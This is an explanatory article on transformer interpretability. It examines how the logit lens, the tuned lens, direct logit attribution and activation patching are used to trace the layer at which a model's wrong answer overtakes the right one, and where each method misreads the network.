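# Tracing layer by layer where a network's answer goes wrong

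## How a transformer forms an answer across its layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of dozens of layers that all have the same design. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have developed several methods that translate the numbers after each layer into words. When a model gets a question wrong, these methods give a ranking of the candidate answers after each layer, which suggests a layer at which the wrong answer took the lead. The main dispute about these methods is how much to trust their readings from the middle of the network.

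### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a state, which has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

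Each layer adds to the state at each position twice. First, its attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, gathers information from their states in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current state. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel. The layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then uses only the state at a single position to compute a second result, which it adds to that state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, links MLPs with the retrieval of stored facts.

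Write h(ℓ) for the state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for what the heads add and m(ℓ) for what the MLP adds. Then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and after the last layer, L, the state is the token's original vector plus every addition along the way:

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds its negative. They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

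To get from the final state to a word, the model first normalises the state, which brings it to a standard scale. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, its logit. Finally the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

z = U · Norm(h(L))

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Softmax preserves the order of the tokens, so we can compare two candidates using only their logits. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, and exp(margin) is the ratio of their probabilities. If the right answer is "basketball" and the wrong one is "baseball", a margin of 2 makes "basketball" about 7.4 times as likely as "baseball", and a margin of −2 reverses those odds.

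The Jordan prompt comes from *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which sketches how the fact gets from the name to the output. At the "Jordan" position, the network combines the current token, "Jordan", with the previous one, "Michael". MLPs use the combination as a key and add what the network has stored about Michael Jordan, including basketball and Chicago. None of this depends on the question, since a position has no access to the tokens after it. The request for a sport comes later, and by the final "of" the network has to select the sport from everything it looked up earlier.

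The additive picture is sometimes almost literally true. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied tasks such as naming a country's capital in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. A key part of the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" was a simple vector addition, which the MLPs typically carried out.

The final state at each position predicts the next token. Only the last position in the prompt predicts the start of the answer, and only there can the network use the whole question, so researchers usually take their readings at that position. A fact that the network looks up at "Jordan" in an early layer does not appear in these readings until a head moves it to the last token, "of". The readings therefore show when the fact arrives there, not when the network looked it up. They also cover only one token. If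 the right answer is New York and the wrong one is New Orleans, both may begin with the token "New", and the margin at that position would be the same for either answer.

### Do the middle layers hold a provisional answer?

On one view, described by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, each layer makes a small update to a hidden prediction of the next token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) summarizes this as the "iterative inference hypothesis": the state entering a layer is already a guess at the final output, and the layer reduces the guess's error. In an example from Northeastern's *Week 1* course notes, decoding the successive states for "Miles Davis plays the" gives "thing" as the top word, then "jazz", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

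The evidence for this view is best for the second half of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran ten maths word problems through Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and decoded the state after each layer. They compared each decoded distribution with the final one by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution Q departs from another, P:

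KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log[P(i) / Q(i)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and large when Q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under P. It began to drop around the middle of the network, where the overlap in the top five tokens also began to rise. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction for the current token but barely changed the predictions for later ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts a distribution that is already forming. Ten prompts is a small sample, though they found the main pattern in other Llama and Qwen models too.

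The case is weaker for the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) decoded the layers of four fairly small open models and found that the earliest readings were mostly very common words. In one model, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top readings after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early readings had changed by the end. Harder tokens also took longer to become the top reading. Articles and other determiners first ranked top at about layer 5, while correct one-token facts first ranked top at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, or 47% and 63% of the way through each model's 32 layers.

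Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine", but it isn't clear that the network itself makes the guess. They used a readout trained to imitate the final output. If a state carries little information about the context, such a readout can do no better than predict words by how common they are. On the same early layers, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix with no training, mostly gave rare tokens. To check for bias from the training, Gupta and colleagues cut the influence of the word "the" on the readout's training a thousandfold, and "the" was still one of the most common early readings. This makes a quirk of the training objective a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that any later layer starts from "the" and corrects it.

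The rival view is that much of what the middle layers compute is an intermediate step toward the answer rather than a provisional answer. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The natural way to reach "eight" is to first identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model does this in one pass, some middle state has to represent "spider", and counting that as a bad guess at the number of legs would be a mistake.

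Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found many such words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from roughly the first third of the network were mostly noise. When the model was asked to count to five and introspect, it wrote out the numbers, but middle-layer readings included "halfway" and "done". In the final few layers, the readings switched to the next token. The network's structure also gives a reason to expect such words. Elhage and colleagues observed that the unembedding matrix interacts mainly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the others free for information that doesn't directly affect the next word.

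It is unsettled how much step-by-step work the middle layers do. Csordás and colleagues tested this on arithmetic and on two-hop questions, where the answer to one part feeds the next, by erasing the states of individual tokens at different depths and measuring the effect. In arithmetic, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps did not extend into deeper layers, which they take as a sign that the model is not building one result on another. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reaches the opposite conclusion from the arithmetic tests in Anthropic's paper, where the intermediate results appeared in separate bands of layers and in the expected order. The experiments used different models and measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

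The two views can both be partly right, at different depths, but they differ on what a middle-layer reading means. Suppose "Chicago" ranks high at the last position halfway through the layers on the Jordan prompt. If layers refine a guess, the model was moving towards a wrong answer and later layers corrected it. If middle layers hold working material, "Chicago" is just information the network has retrieved about Jordan and was never a candidate answer. "Baseball" is harder to interpret, because it could be either a candidate answer or retrieved information.

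### What it would mean for the error to happen at a layer

Now suppose the model answers "baseball". A lens is any method that turns a middle state into a ranking of tokens. After each layer, it gives the margin of "basketball" over "baseball", and the sequence of these margins for one prompt is the prompt's trajectory. The crossing layer is the first layer from which the margin stays below zero through to the output.

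The margin must *stay* negative because brief leads are common and often mean little. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B brought the four option letters into the top ranks in the first half of the network. After that, the leading letter kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On a sentiment task, "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. Treating the first wrong lead as the moment of error would mostly measure the model's default option.

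Even when a wrong answer overtakes the right one at some layer and stays ahead, this is only a fact about the readings. The claim that the error happened at that layer is stronger, and could be false for several reasons.

The change may be gradual. If the margin is 2.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4 over five layers, the fifth is the crossing layer, but it moved the margin by 0.6, the same as each of the three steps before it. The cause may also lie at another position. If the network retrieved the wrong sport at "Jordan" in layer 6 and a head carried it to "of" in layer 20, the margin at "of" will shift toward the wrong answer around layer 20, long after the mistake. Or the wrong answer may already have been in the state, in a form that the lens could not decode until later. And if the network never learned the fact, "basketball" may never have led, so there would be no layer where the wrong answer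 overtook it.

### Present, used and decisive

Most disagreements about such readings involve three easily confused claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the information is present in a state, that the model uses it, and that changing it changes the answer.

The standard tool for testing whether a state contains some information is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property (here, the sport) from a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. If the probe does well on new examples, the information can be extracted from the state. Barez and colleagues stress that little else follows, because the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it.

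Lens readings have the same weakness. The Northeastern notes discuss a well-known result in which a model's middle layers decode to English words while it translates French into Chinese. The model may be working through English, or the unembedding matrix may turn almost any vector into English because it was trained on mostly English text. Even if the English content is real, the readings alone cannot show that the translation depends on it.

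Use is a claim about what later layers do in a normal run: their output depends on the information. To test it, researchers have to interfere with the computation, most often by activation patching. They replace a state in one run with the matching state from another run, let the remaining layers proceed as usual, and see whether the answer changes. With the margin as the measure,

effect = margin in the original run − margin in the patched run

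The replacement often comes from a prompt that differs in one respect, such as "Tiger Woods plays the sport of". If copying a state from the Woods run makes the model answer "golf" for Jordan, that state is decisive, meaning that changing it changes the answer.

If removing information from a state doesn't change the model's answer, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using the information. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* offers an explanation based on the iterative view, in which many heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one does it and probably marks it as done. When that head's contribution is removed, a later head does the job instead, so the answer stays the same even though the model was relying on the earlier head. For this reason, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, warns that experiments which remove layers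 need careful interpretation.

A successful patch can also be misleading. Both sports prompts end in "of", so their last-position states are identical before the first layer, and copying one over the other does nothing. After the last layer, copying must produce the Woods answer, because the unembedding matrix receives only the final state. The patch starts to work somewhere in between, once enough of the answer has reached the last position to determine the output. But the network may have retrieved the sport many layers earlier, at the name.

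## The logit lens and what it misreads

The first lens came from a blog post. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which describes what happens when you take a state from the middle of OpenAI's GPT-2 and treat it as if it were the final state. The model normally applies its last normalisation and its unembedding matrix only after the last layer, L. The logit lens applies both after an earlier layer, ℓ:

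z(ℓ) = U · Norm(h(ℓ))

The method needs no training, and at the last layer it gives exactly the model's own output.

### What the first plots showed

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The plots gave the top token at each layer and position, the rank of the token that the model finally chose, and the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. Very early layers often gave nonsense, though some gave simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved, and in most cases the final choice was already near the top by the middle of the network. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens ranked "oreceptor" first before the model settled on "oregressive".

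The model also makes a small error in this passage, predicting a comma after "model with 175" where the abstract has "billion". At some earlier layers, the lens gave "million". A margin between "billion" and the comma would have left out "million", so it helps to look at the whole ranking before choosing two tokens to compare.

Another prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later began to repeat it. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. nostalgebraist concluded that the network had kept the word in some other form and retrieved it only at the end. If GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, a low rank for "plasma" in the middle layers could have meant either that the word was missing or that the lens couldn't read it yet.

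### What the lens leaves out

The final state is the middle state plus everything the later layers add. Belrose and colleagues point out that the logit lens in effect sets all of these additions to zero, which they call a somewhat arbitrary choice. A reading is therefore the output the model would give if every layer after ℓ added nothing, which never happens in a normal run. Suppose the later layers add about the same vector on every prompt, one that favours "basketball" over "baseball" by 0.5. The earlier layers can then produce a state with a margin of −0.3 that will end at about +0.2, but the lens puts "baseball" ahead.

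### A worked example with two numbers

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a made-up network whose states have only two numbers and which has no normalisation. The right token's row in the unembedding matrix is (1, 0) and the wrong token's row is (0, 1), so the first number in a state is the right token's logit and the second is the wrong token's. The network has three layers:

| Layer | State after the layer | Lens margin | What the layer added | Its share of the margin |
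|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | +0.8 | (1.0, 0.2) | +0.8 |
| 2 | (1.3, 0.3) | +1.0 | (0.3, 0.1) | +0.2 |
| 3 | (1.1, 1.8) | −0.7 | (−0.2, 1.5) | −1.7 |

The right answer leads after layers 1 and 2, and the wrong answer leads after layer 3, so layer 3 is the crossing layer.

The last column comes from direct logit attribution. This method applies the unembedding matrix to what a single layer added, where the lens applies it to the running total. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives this definition for a layer, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) extends it to the difference between two tokens. The difference is the more useful quantity, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Here layer 1's share includes the token's original vector, and the three shares add up to the final margin:

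0.8 + 0.2 − 1.7 = −0.7

So layer 3 introduced the error, mainly by raising the wrong answer's logit by 1.5. It also lowered the right answer's logit by 0.2. The margin alone would look the same if layer 3 had instead erased the right answer. Attribution can also split the −1.7 change in margin among the layer's attention heads and its MLP, because their outputs add up too.

It is also useful for checking whether the crossing layer moved the margin more than the layers before it did.

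### Why the split is only approximate

Real models normalise the final state, so the exact sum no longer holds. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the numbers in the state, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Llama and Qwen models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square instead. In both, the divisor depends on everything that all the layers have written, so no layer's share of the result is independent of the others. Direct logit attribution handles this by taking the divisor from the actual run and treating it as fixed.

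The made-up network shows how large this error can be. The root mean square of the final state (1.1, 1.8) is about 1.49, and dividing by it turns layer 3's share from −1.7 into −1.14. But removing layer 3's contribution would change the state to (1.3, 0.3), whose root mean square is 0.94, and the normalised margin would rise from −0.47 to +1.06. The layer's direct effect is therefore −1.53, which attribution understates by about a quarter.

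Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They compared each attention head's attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state. Across 1,000 passages, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They then replaced the varying divisors with fixed ones, one at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. The resulting model predicted text almost as well, and its discrepancy was zero. The 49% applies to the logit of one token, and some of the error may cancel when we subtract one token's logit from another's. Still, a slightly higher attribution for one head than another is weak evidence that the first head contributed more.

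The lens normalises each layer's state with that layer's own divisor, so a margin of 2 at layer 10 and a margin of 2 at layer 30 can reflect very different gaps in the underlying states. RMSNorm doesn't change the margin's sign, because dividing by a positive number can't change which token scores higher.

### Direct effects and indirect ones

Suppose layer 2 had also written something that didn't directly affect either answer's logit but caused layer 3 to write the wrong answer. Direct logit attribution would still assign the full −1.7 to layer 3, because it identifies the layer that wrote the error into the output, even if an earlier layer caused it.

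*InversionView* (2024) illustrates this with a well-studied circuit in GPT-2, a set of attention heads that identifies which of two named people receives an object. Many of these heads affect the answer mostly through later heads. For these, attribution rarely shows the expected name, and what it does show may be a side effect irrelevant to the task. *InversionView* recommends first finding which heads affect the output directly, then using attribution only on those.

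Erasure causes a different problem. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a small four-layer model in which later components remove what an earlier one wrote. If an early head adds 2 to the margin and a later head removes the same 2, attribution lists two large contributions with opposite signs. Someone tracing an error could easily conclude that the later head was suppressing the right answer, when it was only removing information the model no longer needed.

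### When the encoding changes between layers

So far the example has assumed that every layer writes "right" and "wrong" in the same directions. The logit lens depends on this assumption. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the assumption is that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

Suppose instead that an early layer in the two-number network stores "right" as (0.2, 1.0), and a later layer rotates the state by a quarter turn to (1.0, −0.2). The model answers correctly and never stores the wrong answer. But the lens gives the early state a margin of −0.8, so the wrong answer seems to be well ahead. Attribution is also misleading, because it gives −0.8 to the early layer and +2.0 to the later one, which looks like a mistake followed by a correction.

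In the same early encoding, "wrong" would be (−1.0, 0.2), which the rotation turns into (0.2, 1.0). The lens gives that early state a margin of −1.2. Both answers therefore look wrong at the early layer, so the sign of the margin there doesn't show which one the state encodes.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the later layer swaps the two numbers instead of rotating them, an early state that holds "wrong" is (1.0, 0.2), with a margin of +0.8. The swap changes it to (0.2, 1.0), with a margin of −0.8. The trajectory then appears to show a right answer turning wrong at a late layer, although the error was there from the start.

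nostalgebraist raised this possibility in the original post. A network could rotate its states at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and the lens would produce nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't seem to do this. Each layer adds to the existing state, so leaving the encoding alone is the easy default. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests another. Many parts of a network have to agree on a direction for a concept like basketball, and the direction that makes the model say "basketball" is a natural one for training to settle on. These arguments make a roughly shared encoding likely, but they don't say how close the match should be at any given layer.

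### How badly the lens failed in 2023

In some models the match was poor. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the lens did not extract useful information from GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3. Keeping the last layer in the readout helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B until layer 21 of 32.

In two other small models, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers, the top reading was often the *input* token. On the Jordan prompt, many layers would then read "of". GPT-2's readings, by contrast, had almost never looked like the input, even in its early layers. In *Evolution of LLM Stages*, Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues saw the same repetition in the early layers of smaller Llama models but not in larger ones, and could not tell whether it came from the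 models or from the lens. The repetition is easy to spot when the last token is "of", but it is more misleading when the prompt ends in one of the candidate answers, because that answer would then seem to take an early lead.

Bias is harder to see because the readings can look reasonable. Belrose and colleagues measured it by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, both for the final output and for the lens at a given layer. An unbiased lens would give the same averages, even if it was wrong about individual positions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical output token about one-sixteenth of the probability it should have, and at 5 bits about one-thirty-second. The same measure was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ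 75-fold in size.

This bias can mislead error tracing because it depends on the token and the layer, not on the question. If the lens scores "basketball" too low at layer 10 on all text, "basketball" will tend to trail at layer 10 on the Jordan prompt too. As the bias fades in later layers, the word's score will rise, and the model will appear to have switched answers. Belrose and colleagues compare the lens's readings with the opinions of a rational forecaster, which should not drift in a predictable direction. Since the readings do, they argue, we can't treat the trajectory as a belief that responds to evidence. A simple precaution is to compute the margin between the same two tokens on unrelated prompts. If it follows the same path there, we can infer little from that path about how the model handles the question.

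Token frequency is one source of error in the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues found that in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the lens gave common tokens far less probability on average than the final output did, and that the gap shrank with depth. The lens would therefore tend to give too little probability in early layers to an answer that is a common word.

GPT-2's readout adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the state, which can make early readings look better than they are. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, found a correlation of 0.66 between this amount and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting the fixed amounts worsened the logit lens's rank score at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, so much of its early success evidently came from the larger amounts added to common tokens. The fixed amounts also shift the margin between two tokens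 equally at every layer.

Belrose and colleagues also looked for representational drift, the change from layer to layer in how states encode the same information. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the states, which records how much each number varies across texts and which numbers vary together. They then compared the matrices across layers. Two dimensions with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. After they removed those two, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, which is a particular problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it used the final layer's format. This evidence for drift is indirect, because covariance would also change if layers added new information and left the old encoding alone.

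Another of their tests bears more directly on the depth of an error. They recorded the layer after which the lens's top prediction stopped changing, and checked whether questions that settled later were also ones that Pythia 12B had learned later in training. If the settling layer reflects how hard a question is for the model, the two should be positively correlated. With the logit lens, they were on nine of eleven multiple-choice tasks, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.62. On the other two, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.34, so harder questions seemed to settle slightly earlier. Even within a single model, the layer at which the logit lens settles can therefore be informative on some tasks and misleading on others.

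These results led Belrose and colleagues to train a correction for each layer, which became the tuned lens.

### Newer models

The logit lens did badly on small versions of BLOOM, OPT and GPT-Neo, which are old models. Those failures don't show that it fails on current systems, but few measurements have been made on them. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a tool that runs the lens on Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion. The paper names "basis drift" as a known weakness of the lens, but its tests cover speed, memory and steering, not the accuracy of the readings. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, from November 2026, still bases its warnings about the lens on the earlier findings about drift, bias, BLOOM and OPT.

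The most informative recent check of the logit lens is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues compared it with two other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was their own Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a state would affect later output on average. On a question with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the logit lens found both words in the upper layers. Below layer 58, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea", while the Jacobian lens already found relevant words. (The layer numbers appear to be percentages of the network's depth, which is how Barez and colleagues give them.) On two stranger prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens gave mostly noise at every depth where the Jacobian lens found a coherent sequence of concepts.

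From about layer 62 to layer 92, the logit lens picked up useful intermediate words and increasingly agreed with the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice. Agreement between the two lenses doesn't prove that either is right, since both end with the same unembedding matrix. But the pattern suggests that on a model like Sonnet 4.5, a logit-lens crossing at 70% of depth deserves some attention, while one at 30% is probably noise.

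*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the overall gap between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens is small when the Jacobian lens considers only the next token, as the logit lens does. Most of the Jacobian lens's advantage came from including later tokens. The small gap doesn't establish that the logit lens is good enough for tracing a one-word answer, because tracing an error requires identifying the right layer, and the scoring counted a concept as found if it appeared at *any* layer. A lens could miss the concept for half the network and still get full credit by finding it near the end.

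Even a clear reading can be hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) describes a workshop in which philosophy students tried the lens on Llama 3.1 8B. One student gave the model a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Like "baseball" on the Jordan prompt, "steward" could have been a candidate answer or just a related word. The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from it.

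A demonstration of the browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues later built shows that a reading can differ from a state's effect. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" after layer 20. They copied that state into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands, which the model had completed with "Rome". The model then answered "Paris", so the lens's top word was sensible and closely related to the answer that the rest of the network produced from that state, but did not match it.

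## The tuned lens and the cost of training a readout

The logit lens misreads a middle layer that stores information in a different form from the last layer. The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer, which researchers train on examples. According to FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the method's software, successive layers may rotate, shift or stretch a representation, and the translation has to undo these changes.

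### Training one map per layer

The tuned lens keeps the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix. Before applying them to the state after layer ℓ, it adds a correction that consists of a learned matrix W(ℓ) times the state, plus a learned vector b(ℓ):

z(ℓ) = U · Norm(h(ℓ) + W(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. W and b start at zero, so an untrained tuned lens gives the same readings as the logit lens.

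To train the maps, researchers run the model on ordinary text and record the state after each layer and the final distribution p at each position. The lens turns the state after layer ℓ into a distribution q(ℓ). The training then adjusts W(ℓ) and b(ℓ) in small steps to reduce the average divergence between the two:

average of KL(p‖q(ℓ)) over all positions in the text

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

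In the two-number network, an early layer stored "right" as (0.2, 1.0), and a later layer rotated it to (1.0, −0.2). A trained matrix can make the same quarter turn, which changes the early margin from −0.8 to +1.2. The vector b corrects for a constant shift. If the later layers add 0.5 to the margin for "basketball" on every prompt, b can add the same amount to the early readout, which changes a margin of −0.3 to +0.2.

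Training a tuned lens for a small model takes modest computing power. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set of maps in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) still used their recipe, applying it to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with about 65 million tokens of text for each. But every new model needs its own lens, and each map has about as many parameters as the square of the state's length. Llama 3.1 8B has states of 4,096 numbers, so its lens needs about 17 million parameters per layer and 540 million in all.

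The choice of training text also matters, because the maps learn whatever works on average across that text. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, but trained its lenses on a general text collection with the 2023 settings.

### Why the lens learns from the model's output

The tuned lens is trained on the model's own output rather than the true next word, so it isn't rewarded for being right where the model is wrong. This matters because a state can contain information that the model never uses. A lens trained on true next words would learn to use that information, and could show "basketball" at layer 10 even if the model would never output that word. It would then look as if the model had found the answer and lost it in later layers.

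*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) relies on this property. It gave models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process simple enough that the correct probability of each next symbol is known exactly. In early-to-middle layers, the tuned lens's readings were closer to the correct probabilities than the model's final output was. The lens was not trained on the correct probabilities, so the paper concludes that the model has a nearly optimal prediction partway through and that later layers move away from it. It suggests that habits learned from ordinary text may take over there. This would be an ideal result for someone tracing errors, because it places the fault in the later layers. Whether it holds up depends on what the lens's training rewards.

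### The evidence from 2023

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its readings were less biased than the logit lens's and had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted the next token better. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two lenses on about 205,000 tokens of text in a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the logit lens's top prediction was the true next token 10.8% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the tuned lens. Both reached 39.0% at the last layer, where they are the same. The true token was the tuned lens's top prediction at some layer for 47% of positions, so for about 8% of positions it was the top prediction at an earlier layer but not at the last. Some of these matches will be coincidental, because a lens that defaults to "the" is right whenever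 the next word is "the".

Low bias is weaker evidence than it sounds because the measure compares only averages. A lens that ignored the state and always gave each token its average final probability would have zero bias.

Belrose and colleagues therefore also tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same information. Their method, causal basis extraction, goes like this:

1. Choose a layer and search for the direction in the state that matters most to the lens. To erase a direction, set each state's component along it to the average over the dataset. The direction's influence is the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after the erasure.
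2. Find the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and repeat to get a ranked list.
3. Erase each direction from the model's own states at that layer, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. The lens was evidently not relying on information that the model ignores, which is the usual worry about trained probes. However, layer 18 is three-quarters of the way through this 24-layer model, so the two had few remaining layers in which to diverge.

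In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether an intervention changes the lens's reading and the model's final output in the same way. They replaced a state's content along the ten most influential directions at a layer with content from another text chosen at random. They then compared the two changes using a similarity score that works like the cosine of an angle. In Pythia 160M, the changes agreed better at later layers, and agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

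The tuned lens also did better on the test of whether Pythia 12B's predictions settle at deeper layers for questions it learned later in training. The correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, between 0.16 and 0.66, and higher than the logit lens's on eight. Belrose and colleagues also used the trajectories to detect injected prompts, and found that a lens trained on a base model transfers well to fine-tuned versions of that model.

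### Showing the answer before the model has computed it

From the tuned lens, *Agentic Large Language Models* draws the common conclusion that facts often emerge much earlier in the network than the logit lens suggests. The main objection to the method is that the lens may have supplied those early answers itself.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compare the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer. The Jacobian lens showed words for colour, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the network's depth onward. It also showed "Mars" in some layers, but at lower ranks. They think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token is coming, then outputs the most likely token of that kind at every layer.

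The training makes this hard to avoid. Suppose the first number in a two-number state now stands for "Mars" and the second for "red". Halfway through, the state is (1, 0), because the model has identified the planet but not its colour. Later layers turn this into (0, 1). The logit lens outputs "Mars" from the halfway state, but the tuned lens outputs "red", because its training rewards a matrix that sends (1, 0) straight to (0, 1). The same kind of matrix fixed the quarter turn by undoing a change in encoding. Here it performs a step the model hasn't taken yet, but the loss rewards both equally.

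A single affine map can't reproduce everything the later layers do, because it has to serve all prompts, including those where the answer really is "Mars". But it may be able to learn to look up a fact, since an affine map can perform a vector addition like the one Merullo and colleagues found between "Poland" and "Warsaw".

Suppose the model identifies Mars correctly at 40% of depth and retrieves the wrong colour, "blue", at 70%. If it often makes this mistake, the lens can learn it from the training text and show "blue" from 40% onward, so the error seems to come from the layers that correctly identified the planet. If the mistake is peculiar to this prompt, the lens may instead show "red" from 40% and switch to "blue" at 70%. This places the error at the right depth, but "red" is the lens's prediction of what usually follows, and the model may never have computed it.

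### Does training on the model's output answer the objection?

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gives the standard reply, which it attributes to Belrose and colleagues, that the lens can't learn anything beyond what the model has already computed because it learns only from the model's output. This is true of the whole model but not of the model up to layer ℓ, because the output also depends on all the later layers and the loss trains the lens to predict what they will do.

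The mathematics makes this plain. If the readout could take any form, the one with the lowest loss would give, for each state h,

q(h) = average of p over all positions whose state after layer ℓ is h

The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from the current layer's state, though its affine form limits how good that prediction can be.

The hidden Markov result then has another possible explanation. A forecast averages over many similar cases. If the model's final outputs scatter around the correct probabilities, their average will tend to be closer to correct than a typical single output, even if no middle layer contains a better prediction. The paper's own explanation could still be right, but the lens's training doesn't rule out this alternative.

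The tests from 2023 also don't show whether the tuned lens reads what a layer holds or skips ahead to the answer. Erasing "Mars" from the state would change the model's final answer, and it would change the lens's reading whether the lens shows "Mars" or has skipped ahead to "red". A lens that already shows "red" would even do better when the directions of the two changes are compared, because its reading will move more like the final output. A good forecaster's readings should also settle later on hard questions, because their answers are harder to predict. All three results show that the tuned lens is a good forecaster that uses information the model also uses.

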